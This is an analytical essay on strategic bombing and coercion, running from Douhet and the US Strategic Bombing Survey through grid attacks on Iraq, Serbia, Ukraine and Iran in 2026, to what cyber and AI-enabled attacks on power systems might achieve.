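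Douhet imagined a bombing unit dropping about 20 tons of explosive, incendiary and gas bombs on the centre of a city, bringing the city's life to a halt by the next day. With 50 such units, an air force could attack 50 places a day. People in cities not yet hit would flee to the countryside, nobody could keep public services running, and the population would "rise up and demand an end to the war" before its army and navy had time to mobilise. He thought anti-aircraft guns were a waste of resources and quick repair was impossible. As evidence of panic, he cited a funeral in Brescia for the victims of a small raid, where a mourner mistook a bird for an enemy plane. According to Harrison, in *Economic Warfare in Twentieth-Century History and Strategy*, influential thinkers before the world wars also expected the threat of blockade, and later of bombing, to deter aggression.

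Douhet's 50 units would have dropped 1,000 tons a day. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) counted 1.36 million tons of Allied bombs dropped inside Germany's borders, which his force would have needed almost four years to drop. Germany still fought until Allied armies had overrun most of the country. The bombing was an imperfect test of his theory, because the Allies did not use gas and took years to build up their bomber fleets.

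### Morale in Germany

The US Secretary of War set up the Survey in November 1944 to find out what the bombing had achieved. Its staff followed the armies into Germany, questioned almost all the surviving German leaders, and collected records. They estimated that bombing had killed at least 305,000 people, wounded 780,000 and left 7.5 million homeless. The dead were fewer than one German in 200, far below McNamara's later threshold for a destroyed society.

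*The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947), a report by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, draws on interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 communities in June and July 1945. Douhet was right that bombing would make people miserable. People in bombed towns were more afraid, more willing to surrender and less trusting of their leaders than people elsewhere. By the beginning of 1944, three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost.

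The biggest difference in morale was between unbombed towns and lightly bombed ones. Morale in the most heavily bombed towns was no worse than in towns of the same size with much lighter damage. The investigators thought this was partly because heavy bombing made people apathetic, and so easier for the regime to control, and partly because the most demoralised people had left. They concluded that light raids spread as widely as possible would have lowered the country's morale more than concentrated attacks on a few cities.

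But depressed Germans did not overthrow their government, and most kept going to work. They directed much of their anger at the Nazi leadership, but the Gestapo arrested about one adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence in 1944, and courts passed more death sentences every year. The Survey judged that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. Germans talking to their occupiers a few weeks after the defeat had good reason to exaggerate their disloyalty to Hitler, so the investigators also studied secret official reports on morale and 2,200 captured letters. These too showed a population losing hope.

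The British raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 came closest to fulfilling Douhet's prediction. They destroyed about a third of the city's houses, and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end. The British later wrecked one major city after another, but no later raid shocked the German leadership as much.

### German factories, oil and railways

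German arms production tripled after Speer took office in early 1942, even as the bombing grew heavier. One reason was that Germany had started the war with much spare capacity. Many factories worked a single shift, and relatively few women had industrial jobs. Most large plants stood at the edges of cities, away from the areas the British were burning. The Survey studied ten bombed cities in detail and found that production usually recovered within a few weeks.

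Attacks on single industries also disappointed the Allies at first. In August 1943 American bombers hit Schweinfurt, whose district made about half of Germany's ball bearings, and by September output had fallen to 35 percent of its earlier level. The Americans lost 62 of 228 bombers in a second raid in October, so they stayed away for four months. The Germans moved production to scattered sites, redesigned equipment to use other bearings, and drew on their stocks. The investigators found that the raids had no measurable effect on essential war production. They also noticed that bombs damaged factory buildings much more than the machine tools inside. Although the Allies hit every known aircraft plant in Germany in the spring of 1944, the country produced 39,807 aircraft that year, up from 15,596 in 1942.

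The attack on oil, which began in May 1944, was much more effective, mainly because the bombers kept returning. Production at the synthetic fuel plants fell from an average of 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 in September. At Leuna, the largest plant, several thousand workers restored partial production about ten days after the first raid. The Allies bombed the plant again less than three weeks after the first raid. Over the following year they attacked it 22 times with 18,328 tons of bombs, and its production averaged 9 percent of capacity. Germany assigned as many as 350,000 people to repairing and rebuilding its oil plants, but by early 1945 it had 1,200 tanks on the Vistula that could not move for lack of fuel.

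The Survey called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. From September 1944 the Allies bombed railway yards, bridges and canals on a much larger scale. The railways loaded about 900,000 freight cars in one week of August 1944 and 214,000 in the first week of March 1945. Factories, power stations and locomotives ran out of coal. Dispersal had protected industry from direct hits, but dispersed firms had to move parts between more places, so the loss of the railways hurt them badly. In March 1945 Speer told Hitler that the economy would inevitably collapse within four to eight weeks.

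The investigators thought that German armies would have had to stop fighting within a few months even if nobody had invaded Germany itself. That is a strong claim for the effect of bombing, but it doesn't support Douhet's theory, because the bombing that mattered most deprived the army of fuel and ammunition. Hitler's government never conceded, and Allied armies reached Germany's factories before the shortages had taken full effect at the front.

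### Japan in 1945

Japan suffered about as much physical damage as Germany from less than an eighth of the bomb tonnage, according to the Survey's 1946 report on the Pacific war. Its cities were more vulnerable to fire, its air defences were weaker, and the attacks were concentrated in a few months. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers dropped 1,667 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo, burning 15 square miles of the city and killing or injuring about 185,000 people. By August they had destroyed about 40 percent of the built-up area of 66 cities. Air attacks, including the atomic bombs, killed about 330,000 people by the Survey's early estimate, and 8.5 million people left the cities.

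The Survey estimated that 60,000 to 70,000 people died at Hiroshima on 6 August, and about 40,000 at Nagasaki three days later. Matching the damage at Hiroshima with conventional weapons would have taken 220 bombers. Yet trains ran through the city again within 48 hours, and the large factories on its outskirts could have resumed nearly normal production within 30 days.

The naval blockade had already crippled the economy by then. Japan entered the war with about 6 million tons of merchant shipping, acquired 4.1 million more, and lost 8.9 million, more than half of it to submarines. Oil imports had ended by April 1945, and the average diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,680. The investigators estimated that the loss of imports alone would have left war production 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak by August. Many of the bombed refineries had no oil to refine, so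 the bombing partly destroyed industry that the blockade had already idled.

The Soviet Union joined the war on 9 August and attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria. This also ended Japan's diplomatic hopes, because Tokyo had been asking Moscow since May to mediate a peace.

### Why Japan surrendered

Sempa (2015), a writer on geopolitics, thinks the fire raids and the atomic bombs broke Japanese resistance, just as Douhet had predicted. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey published two reports on the same day in July 1946. In its summary report, it saw little point in assigning the surrender to any one cause. In *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), it called air supremacy "the major factor" in the timing of the surrender. In both, it concluded that Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by November, without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or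 an invasion. That conclusion assumes that the blockade and ordinary bombing would have continued, and it relies on the memories of leaders who had already surrendered.

According to the study notes in SAASS Wiki's *Robert Pape, Bombing to Win (1996)*, Pape attributes Japan's surrender to military vulnerability. He argues that the Soviet attack in Manchuria convinced Japan's leaders that they could not protect the homeland, and that neither city bombing nor the atomic bombs were decisive. The notes largely agree but argue that Pape underrates bombing, which helped to defeat Japan alongside the other pressures.

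The sequence of decisions supports parts of each account. By February 1944 a Japanese admiral, Takagi, had concluded from Japan's losses of ships and planes and its shortage of raw materials that it could not win. General Tojo's government fell that July, after the Americans took Saipan and before the main bombing campaign began. By early August 1945 the six men of the Supreme War Direction Council agreed that the war should end, but three wanted better terms than unconditional surrender. Hiroshima and the Soviet attack did not change this split. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic bombs to bring in the Emperor, who decided to surrender.

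Military defeat and blockade had therefore persuaded part of the leadership long before the final week. The atomic bombs gave the prime minister his argument for involving the Emperor, but the Soviet attack came so soon after Hiroshima that historians cannot separate the effects of the two. Some officers also gave reasons that fit punishment better than denial. General Takashima told the Survey that even if the army repelled an invasion, it could no longer protect the Japanese people from extermination.

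Japan's leaders were not driven to surrender by a public uprising. The share of Japanese who believed victory was impossible rose from 2 percent in June 1944 to 68 percent just before the surrender, and more than half of those people gave air attack as the main reason. But the Survey thought most people would have passively faced death if the Emperor had ordered them to fight on.

### Pape's case for denial

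In *Bombing to Win*, Pape (1996) challenged the accepted view that states win concessions by threatening civilians. He argued that coercion in conventional wars works through denial, by exploiting the opponent's military weaknesses. Punishment rarely works, he argued, because a modern state will usually accept heavy losses to keep its territory. Pape's research centre says the book analyses more than thirty air campaigns, while other accounts give 40 cases, probably by counting separate demands within a campaign. He rated how exposed the target's civilians and armed forces were, and counted a campaign as a success if the target conceded while it could still have fought on. By that rule, the bombing of Germany failed even though the Allies won the war.

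Pape's comparison of two American bombing campaigns in Vietnam illustrates his argument. President Johnson's bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 failed, while President Nixon's in 1972 succeeded. Pape found that the North was as determined in 1972 as before, its civilians were less exposed to bombing, and the bombers hit nearly the same military targets. He attributed the different result to a change in the North's strategy. It had been supporting a guerrilla war that needed few supplies, but in 1972 it launched a conventional offensive that needed large amounts of fuel and ammunition, which bombing could cut off.

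Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested the theory on every attempt at coercion by air power they could identify between 1917 and 1999. They found 53, of which 19 (36 percent) succeeded, according to The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013). Using probit analysis, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of success while holding the others constant, they found that success was more likely when the target's armed forces were more vulnerable. Neither greater civilian vulnerability nor the target's type of government made a difference. Attackers who demanded a change of leadership succeeded less often.

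This is good evidence against Douhet, but with only 19 successes, the test could miss a modest effect of civilian suffering. Governments that gave in before anyone made an open threat would not appear in the data. A study of air power up to 1999 also could not include a modern state that had lost most of its essential services for months.

War on the Rocks, a site on defence and strategy, summarises the main objections to Pape. John Warden, who devised the five rings theory, complained in 1997 that Pape undervalued attacks on leaders and focused too much on armies, although many wars are about more than territory. Barry Watts thought Pape's theory was too mechanical and left too little room for chance and confusion. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman drew on NATO's 1999 campaign against Serbia, where air attack worked alongside other pressures. Another objection, in an article from Air University,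 a US Air Force institution, is that Pape's conclusion gives commanders little help in planning a campaign.

Byman and Waxman's objection matters most for Japan. To apply Pape's categories, an analyst must decide which pressure persuaded the target, but the Japanese government faced blockade, military defeat, fire raids, atomic bombs and Soviet entry into the war at once. Classifying Japan's surrender as a success for denial therefore depends on a disputed interpretation of events over a few days in August 1945. Germany doesn't pose this problem, because years of punishment bombing won no concessions there.

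### Destruction and the authority to surrender

Great destruction did not by itself make either country surrender. Japan's government held out for five months after the Tokyo fire raid, and Hitler's for almost two years after Hamburg. An attacker who expected a few ruined cities to force a surrender would have had to continue or give up, and both Allied air forces continued. This is one way an attack meant to coerce a country can move towards causing its collapse, even if no one chose that aim.

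The Survey described a plan that would have taken Japan much further in that direction. It estimated that 5,200 tons of bombs on tunnels, a rail ferry, bridges and sections of track would have cut the railways into five separate zones. That was a twentieth of the tonnage dropped on the cities, though keeping the lines closed would have taken about 7,800 tons a month. The investigators expected this to leave Japan "a series of isolated communities" that could not move food to its cities, and they recommended it as a quicker way to force a surrender. The effects would have been close to societal collapse unless the government had given in quickly and the Americans had then let the trains run.

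Japan's government could surrender because it still worked. The council could meet, and the Emperor could settle its dispute and announce the decision to the country. Japan still had about 2 million troops and more than 9,000 planes in the home islands, and almost all the troops obeyed. Douhet overlooked the need for a working government. He invited his readers to calculate how few bombing units it would take to cut Rome's rail, telephone and radio links and destroy its governing bodies in a day. If the population had then risen up to demand peace, there would have been no government left in the capital to negotiate it.

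In Germany a working government prolonged the war. Its police and propaganda ministry, which might have carried out a decision to stop, kept people at their jobs instead. After Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, his successor, Admiral Dönitz, still had enough authority over the armed forces for them to surrender about a week later, but by then the Allies had taken by force most of what they wanted.

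### Where the comparison with cyber attack fails

Libicki uses the record of bombing to caution enthusiasts for cyber war. He thinks Douhet's thesis had no support until 1999, when Serbia made a concession over Kosovo after NATO bombed it, and even that case is arguable. If fire raids couldn't break German morale, blackouts look even less likely to break anyone's. Some 20 million Germans lost water, gas or electricity to the bombing, many for long periods, and they did not bring down their government.

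But the Allies' demand in 1945 was also unusually large, because unconditional surrender meant the end of the Nazi regime. Horowitz and Reiter's finding about demands for new leaders suggests that this made coercion harder. A state that only wanted its opponent to stay out of a war over an island would be asking for much less. If it had cut the power with a cyber attack, it could also offer to restore it, whereas the Allies could not restore the houses they had destroyed in Hamburg. For both reasons, cyber attack might coerce better than bombing did.

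An AI-enabled attack could also unfold faster. Germany had years to scatter its factories, build shelters and train repair crews while the bomber fleets were still growing. Britain and the United States lost more than 158,000 airmen in Europe as they expanded the bombing. If AI agents did most of the work, a state could attack hundreds of towns in one night with few losses of its own. That would be closer to what Douhet imagined than anything an air force did in the 1940s, so the German record may understate the shock of such an attack.

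It may also overstate how long the attack would last. Leuna's workers could not stop the bombers from finding the plant again, and the same type of bomb that worked in May still worked in July. Hackers usually need a new way in each time, though AI could help them find one sooner. Libicki points out that aircraft designers were competing against fixed laws of physics, while attackers in cyberspace compete against defenders who adapt.

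The Allies never made German electricity a main target, so the effect of attacking a modern power grid went largely untested. They held back partly because they believed that the grid could easily switch power from one region to another. The Survey found that they were mistaken. German officials had feared that the Allies would discover how fragile the supply was, and the loss of 45 large power stations would have removed almost 40 percent of the country's generating capacity. Later American planners did attack power stations, in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Pape thought that supporters of the strikes on Iraq prevailed in 1990 partly because American defence officials had forgotten that the campaigns in Korea and Vietnam had failed.

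## Attacks on power and water systems from Iraq in 1991 to Iran in 2026

The United States blacked out Iraq in 1991, NATO blacked out most of Serbia in 1999, and Russia began attacking Ukraine's energy system in 2022. In April 2026 the United States threatened to destroy every power plant and bridge in Iran. A blackout stops pumps, heating and hospital equipment in much the same way whether a missile or malware causes it, so these cases give some idea of what a large cyber attack might do to a population and its government.

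### Iraq, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States set out to remove the Iraqi army. John Warden, then an air force colonel at the Pentagon, quickly drew up a six-day bombing plan. He called it Instant Thunder, in contrast to Rolling Thunder, the slow bombing of North Vietnam that had failed in the 1960s.

Warden compared a state to a body and divided it into five rings. The leadership, at the centre, was the brain. Next came what he called system essentials, mainly electricity and oil, which he likened to food and oxygen. Then came the transport network, the population and, on the outside, the armed forces, which fought off intruders like white blood cells. Warden expected a state without electricity to be as helpless as a body without oxygen. He also wanted to hit everything vital almost at once, so that the enemy would have no time to adapt as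 Germany had. A government that lost its power stations, telephone exchanges and command bunkers in the same few nights would have little left to repair them with.

The generals in the Gulf adopted many of Warden's targets but would not rely on paralysis alone, so they added weeks of attacks on the Iraqi army. Baghdad lost power within minutes of the first strikes on 17 January 1991. Roytburg (2026) writes in the Fortune article *Trump threatens to ‘take out’ all of Iran in one night* that missiles carrying carbon fibre, which short-circuits power lines, disabled about 85 percent of Iraq's electricity supply in the opening hours. This probably overstates the fibre's effect, because ordinary bombs caused most of the lasting damage over the following weeks. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, commissioned by the US Air Force, estimated that Iraq had lost about 88 percent of its generating capacity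 by the end of the war. That figure includes both wrecked plants and plants that were only cut off from the grid.

American planners wanted aircrews to aim at the transformers and switchyards outside the power stations and to spare the generators, which take much longer to replace. The instruction didn't reliably reach the squadrons, which worked from standard target guides, so pilots bombed generator halls and did more lasting damage than the planners had intended.

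The Iraqi government counted about 2,300 civilians killed by the bombing, while the American demographer Beth Daponte estimated about 3,500. Many more people died after the bombing stopped. Without electricity, water plants could not pump or purify water, and raw sewage ran into the rivers people drank from. Martti Ahtisaari, who led a United Nations mission to Iraq in March 1991, called the results "near-apocalyptic".

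Nobody knows how many people the loss of services killed. A Harvard team that visited that spring predicted that at least 170,000 children under five would die within a year. Alberto Ascherio and colleagues, in a household survey published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992, estimated that about 46,900 more children than normal had died between January and August 1991. In 1993 Daponte estimated that the war's effects on health had killed about 111,000 people of all ages.

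The Harvard figure was a forecast that depended on how fast Iraq could restore its services. The other two reflect everything that happened to Iraqis that year, including trade sanctions that blocked spare parts, a mass uprising, and the flight of more than a million people from the army that crushed it. Estimates for the rest of the decade have proved less reliable. In 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared later surveys and concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the best-known figures on child deaths under sanctions. Their finding is compatible with a short, sharp rise in deaths in 1991. Even the lowest of the three estimates is more than ten times the number of civilians killed by the bombing.

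Iraq still did not collapse in the sense this report uses. Daponte's estimate of 111,000 deaths is about 0.6 percent of a population of roughly 18 million. In March 1991, with the grid barely working, the government lost control of most of its provinces and won them back within weeks. This is strong evidence against Warden's theory, since a paralysed state could not have moved troops and reimposed its rule. By May engineers had restored almost a quarter of the prewar power supply, and they recovered much of the rest over the next few years by stripping wrecked plants for parts.

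The blackout did not get Iraq out of Kuwait either. Saddam Hussein offered a conditional withdrawal in mid-February, which the coalition rejected, and ordered a retreat after the ground attack began on 24 February. Pape argues that Saddam was willing to leave because of the damage to the Iraqi army. The blackout was meant to paralyse the country, but after the war Warden also saw it as a means of coercion. He told *The Washington Post* in June 1991 that Saddam could not restore the electricity without help, so the coalition could allow repairs in return for concessions, which gave it "long-term leverage". The leverage proved weak. Iraqi engineers repaired more than Warden had expected, and Saddam stayed in power until the United States invaded in 2003.

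### Serbia, 1999

NATO began bombing Serbia on 24 March 1999 to make President Slobodan Milošević withdraw his forces from Kosovo, where they were driving out the ethnic Albanian majority. The alliance had expected him to give in within days. When he did not, it expanded its targets beyond air defences and troops to bridges, factories and, in May, the electricity system.

NATO first attacked the grid with the BLU-114/B, a successor to the carbon-fibre warheads of 1991. According to Roytburg, the bomb releases clouds of treated filaments that settle on transformers and high-voltage lines and short-circuit them, leaving most of the equipment intact. On the night of 2 May, it knocked out more than 70 percent of Serbia's grid. NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, told reporters the next day that the alliance now had "its finger on the light switch". Libicki later imagined hackers posing almost exactly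 the same threat.

A weapon that spares the equipment also makes repairs easy. Serbian crews cleaned off the filaments and restored most of the supply within about a day. NATO blacked out the country again the following week, and the crews restored power again. Later in May, NATO bombed the transformer yards with explosives, which kept the power off for longer. An attacker can bargain with reversible damage only if the victim cannot reverse it first, and Serbia repaired the damage from the soft bombs too quickly for NATO to use it as leverage.

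The longer blackouts stopped water pumps, leaving many households in Belgrade without running water. Hospitals ran on generators. When reporters asked Shea about this on 25 May, he said that if Milošević wanted his people to have water and electricity, he had only to accept NATO's conditions and the campaign would stop. Human Rights Watch later counted about 500 civilian deaths from the whole bombing campaign. Researchers have found no indirect death toll comparable to Iraq's. The power cuts lasted weeks in late spring, and the country's health service was still working when the war ended.

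Milošević accepted the terms on 3 June, after 72 days of bombing. By then Russia had stopped supporting him, NATO was discussing a ground invasion, and the alliance had dropped its earlier demand for free movement of its troops throughout Serbia. These developments could help explain his decision, though air power enthusiasts took it as proof that strikes on a country's economy can work without an invasion. Stephen Hosmer of RAND, who studied the decision in 2001, concluded that Milošević settled mainly because he expected much heavier bombing if he refused. This fits Schelling's rule that the threat of further harm is what persuades an opponent. It also fits the statements in which Shea told Belgrade what NATO wanted and what would happen to the electricity supply once it complied.

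### Ukraine since 2022

Russia fired more than 80 missiles at Ukrainian cities on 10 October 2022, many of them at power facilities, and continued with waves of missiles and drones through the winter. President Vladimir Putin called the first attack retaliation for an explosion on the bridge to Crimea. Russian officials also said the strikes targeted the power supply of Ukraine's armed forces and arms industry. On 24 November the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, made the coercive aim explicit when he said that Ukraine's leaders could end their people's suffering by meeting Russia's demands, which included territory that Ukraine still held.

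By mid-November 2022, Russian strikes had disabled almost half of Ukraine's energy system, according to the prime minister. An attack on 23 November forced all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control off the grid and left Kyiv without water. Engineers restored the water within about two days. Regular power shortages had ended by late February, and Ukraine resumed electricity exports in April. In that first winter, Russia mostly hit substations and transformers. Ukraine kept spares, received hundreds more from abroad, and had connected its grid to the rest of Europe's a few weeks after the invasion began.

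In the spring of 2024, Russia began concentrating its attacks on power stations. That April it destroyed the Trypillia plant, the largest near Kyiv, in a single attack. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that by June Ukraine had lost 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half of its peak demand the previous winter. Crews can't replace a turbine hall the way they replace a transformer, and Russia kept attacking the same plants, as Allied bombers had done at Leuna. Rolling blackouts of many hours a day became normal.

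The winter of 2025–26 was even harder for Ukraine's cities, because Russia also attacked gas production and the plants that heat apartment blocks. In January 2026, with temperatures far below freezing, a strike cut the heating to roughly half of Kyiv's apartment buildings. The mayor advised residents to leave temporarily if they had somewhere else to go, and Zelensky declared an energy emergency. This came closer to what an attacker seeking collapse would want than anything Iraq or Serbia suffered, but the government, army, banks and railways kept working.

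In May 2022, before the energy campaign, 82 percent of Ukrainians polled by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology said that Ukraine should give up no territory under any circumstances. The share was 85 percent in December 2022, during the first blackouts, and 87 percent the following February. In an October 2022 poll by the institute, 86 percent said that Ukraine should fight on even if Russia kept shelling its cities.

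That determination later weakened. The share refusing any loss of territory fell to 65 percent by February 2024 and about 51 percent by the end of that year. The blackouts do not explain the first part of the fall well, because it came in a winter when Russia attacked the energy system much less, after Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive had failed and while American aid was stuck in Congress. The power-station strikes of 2024 may have added to the fall. The figure then stopped falling, and in January 2026, with much of Kyiv unheated, a little over half still rejected giving up the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, even in return for security guarantees. The institute could not poll people under occupation or many of the refugees abroad, and the government might have conceded or refused whatever the public thought. Still, by the end of that winter Ukraine had not handed over the territory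 Russia demanded.

Ukraine depended throughout on transformers, electricity and air-defence missiles from abroad. Without them, the same attacks would have cut off services for much longer. A country might also lose services for longer if its suppliers were attacked at the same time, which is easier to imagine with software than with missiles.

### Iran, March and April 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces. It also blocked the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. President Donald Trump wrote in early March that he would accept only unconditional surrender, but by the end of the month he was mainly demanding that Iran reopen the strait.

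Trump first threatened the power plants on 21 March, saying he would "obliterate" them, starting with the biggest, unless Iran fully opened the strait. According to ABC News' *7 times Trump said he'd launch devastating strikes on Iran* (2026), he postponed the strikes for five days on 23 March and for another ten on 26 March, citing talks both times. He eventually set the deadline at 8 p.m. Washington time on Tuesday 7 April.

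The threats became more extreme as it approached. At a press conference on 6 April, Trump said the United States could demolish every bridge and power plant in Iran within four hours, leaving the plants "never to be used again". According to WYSU's *Trump reiterates threats to bomb Iran's power plants and bridges* (2026), he also said "we don't want that to happen" and suggested that the United States might help Iran rebuild. The next morning he posted that "a whole civilization will die tonight, never to be brought back again", adding that he did not want this but that it probably would happen.

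Iran did not reopen the strait in response. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Issues Ultimatum to Hit Iran Power Plants After Rescue* (2026) reports that Iran would resume normal traffic only after it was compensated for war damage. Iran also kept attacking energy sites in the Gulf, including the headquarters of Kuwait's oil industry. *Trump's dire warning to Iran* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Iranian officials called on young people to form human chains around power plants and bridges. The Revolutionary Guards, the military force that answers to the Supreme Leader, warned that they would hit American-linked oil and gas facilities in ways that could disrupt the industry for years. Roytburg also wrote that the strikes Trump had threatened would almost certainly be war crimes, because international law protects what civilians need to survive.

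Less than two hours before the deadline, Trump announced a two-week truce that Pakistan had mediated. That morning, American aircraft had struck more than 50 military targets on Kharg Island, Iran's main oil port, but the United States did not carry out its threatened attack on the country's power plants and bridges. Iran agreed to open the strait but stopped traffic again within two days because of Israeli attacks in Lebanon. It also claimed victory because Trump had called its ten-point plan a workable basis for talks.

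Trump said afterwards that the threat had helped to bring Iran to the negotiating table, according to Arab Times' *Trump Stands by ‘Civilization’ Threat* (2026). It may have helped, since a truce so close to the deadline suggests that somebody in Tehran took the threat seriously. But Pakistan had been pressing both governments for days, and oil at $116 a barrel gave Washington its own reason to stop. At most, the threat achieved a meeting and a reopening that lasted about a day. The talks in Pakistan failed on 12 April, and the United States began a blockade of Iranian ports.

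### Iran from May to December

The same sequence of threat, deadline and postponement recurred in May, June, July and August. The coercion was partly mutual, because Iran was threatening the world's oil supply while Trump threatened Iran's electricity. On 17 June the two presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its highly enriched uranium and could immediately sell its oil freely. Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) called the oil provision a major American concession. Both countries therefore gained something substantial after three months of threats, though the American gain was on paper.

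The agreement lasted three weeks. Iran attacked ships in the strait, and the United States began nearly two weeks of daily strikes. On about 14 July Trump said the United States would hit power plants and bridges the following week "unless they get to the table and negotiate", according to Naharnet's *Trump threatens to hit Iran power plants next week if no deal* (2026). This time American forces hit some of them. On 17 July Iran's energy ministry acknowledged attacks on power infrastructure in the south and asked people to use less electricity. By that morning the renewed strikes had killed at least 38 people and wounded more than 400, according to Associated Press' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026). Those figures cover attacks of all kinds, not only those on power infrastructure.

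Iran's state power company said that month that the grid had lost about 4,200 megawatts of capacity, with damage at more than 2,000 sites and a cost of about $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *'Use less electricity'*. The Yeshiva World's *Iran’s Power Grid Under Heavy Strain After War Damage, Heat Wave* (2026) dates those losses from the start of the war, so July's strikes caused only part of them. Roytburg gives the combined capacity of Iran's thermal power plants as 78,000 megawatts, all of which the president had threatened to eliminate in four hours. The losses over five months equaled about 5 percent of that capacity.

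Losing even 5 percent did harm because the system already had too little capacity. Several cities lost power for hours at a time during a heat wave, though Iran had suffered rolling blackouts for years before the war. *The Washington Post* also found shortages of water and fuel, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad. Destroying the whole grid would have been much harder than the threats implied. Iran has about 130 thermal plants and is more than three times the size of Iraq. In *Where are Iran's most important power plants?*, Knox (2026) calls the grid one of the most decentralised in the world, but thinks repeated hits could still wear it down.

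Iran answered the July strikes by hitting the same kind of target in a neighbouring country. An attack set fire to a power and desalination plant in Kuwait and damaged some of its generating units, according to the broadcaster Iran International. Mohammad Reza Bahonar, a senior Iranian politician, said that if the United States attacked Iran's infrastructure, none would remain in the region. Kuwait and its neighbours drink desalinated seawater, so his threat extended to their water as well as their power.

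That threat seems to have worked better than Trump's. On 31 July he said that American forces would hit Iran very hard. A day later he called off the planned attack, which he later described as one of the biggest US operations since the Second World War. He had spoken to the Saudi crown prince that Saturday. According to Associated Press' *Iran déjà vu* (2026), the prince warned him of the damage to the world economy if Tehran hit back at America's Gulf allies. Gulf News' *Trump frequently announces he's halting strikes in Iran. But they keep happening* quotes Trump as saying that he cancelled the attack partly for "the survival of a successful and prosperous Iran". ABC News counted this as the seventh such threat and judged that the tactic had not worked so far.

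Four months later the two sides are still deadlocked. The strikes on power plants have not resumed, and the United States relies on its blockade, which had turned back 163 ships by 4 December, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Trump says he no longer needs a deal. The Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported that in November he again listed power plants and bridges among possible targets and claimed that American forces could destroy 38 bridges in an hour. According to the newspaper, he also called a return to war very unlikely.

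Iran says the strait will stay closed until the United States meets all seven of its conditions. Tehran has published no official list, but the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat infers from officials' statements that the conditions include an end to sanctions and the blockade, compensation for damage, and guarantees against further attacks. Washington insists that the shipping lanes are open and that oil exports from the Gulf have recovered. A Revolutionary Guards commander says only five or six ships a day now get through, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). On 1 December, Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart talks, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

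### Telling a threat from a plan to destroy

Trump's post of 7 April describes total destruction almost word for word, saying that a civilisation would die and never return. Yet the threat had every element that Schelling thought coercion needed, including a demand that Iran's government could meet, a deadline, and at least a hint that Iran would be spared if it complied. An intelligence analyst in Tehran who had only the post would have had good reason to expect total destruction, but statements from the previous seventeen days also showed three postponements, a mediator whom both sides were using, and a president who talked of rebuilding the country he was threatening to destroy.

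An attacker's choice of targets is better evidence of its aim than the wording of its threats. On the day of the deadline, the United States bombed military sites on Kharg Island but left the power plants standing, so it could still threaten to destroy them. An attacker that wanted total destruction would have had no reason to wait and would have started with whatever takes longest to replace. Attacks on repair crews, spare parts and warehouses would also suggest that aim, since an attacker that means to let the power be restored has no reason to stop repairs. A pause after the victim makes an offer would suggest coercion instead. None of these signs is conclusive. In Iraq, American pilots bombed generators that their own planners wanted to spare, and an Iraqi engineer could not have known that from the wreckage.

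Iran also had reason to read the American threats less charitably. Its enemies had begun the war by killing its leader during nuclear negotiations, so a promise to stop was hard to trust. The demand also kept changing. Within a few days Trump told Iran to open the strait, told American allies that opening it was up to them, and said that the United States should charge tolls there. The post of 7 April also announced that regime change had already happened, which left it unclear whether Iran's government could still save itself by complying. A target that can't work out how to comply will treat a coercive threat much like a plan to destroy it, and might strike first.

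Repeated threats cause a different kind of misreading. A government that has correctly treated six threats as bargaining will probably treat the seventh the same way, but an attacker tired of being ignored may carry it out. This partly happened in July, when American forces hit bridges and power facilities after months of holding back.

Iranian officials knew who was threatening them, what was still standing and how many hours they had left. If a cyber attack shut down a country's grid overnight, with no demand and no identified attacker, its government would have only the damage to judge by. Engineers might need days to find out whether the software had switched the equipment off or wrecked it.

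## What cyber attacks have done and how far they fall short of collapse

No cyber attack has yet put a government in that position. The largest blackout caused by hackers came on 23 December 2015, when about 230,000 customers in Ukraine lost electricity for up to six hours. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) attributes the attack to a cyberwarfare unit of the Russian military and gives the number affected as "over 200,000 people". But power companies count customers, and a customer is usually a whole household, so probably more than half a million people lost power. Crews restored it by driving to the substations and operating them by hand.

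Russia made no demand, so its aim is uncertain. A month earlier, saboteurs had blown up pylons that carried Ukrainian electricity to Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014, and some analysts saw the hack as retaliation. The sabotage did far more harm than the hack, cutting power to most of Crimea's roughly two million people, many of them for days.

Russia's second blackout by cyber attack, in Kyiv in 2016, cut about a fifth of the city's electricity consumption. It probably affected about as many people as the first but lasted only 75 minutes. Missiles later did much more damage to the same grid, and on 17 November 2022 President Zelensky said that more than 10 million Ukrainians were without power. Russia also tried to cripple Ukraine's communications and energy with cyber attacks at the start of the invasion, but Bahrami and colleagues write that the attacks were small and Ukraine recovered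 quickly. Russian hackers then turned mainly to collecting intelligence for the missile and drone strikes.

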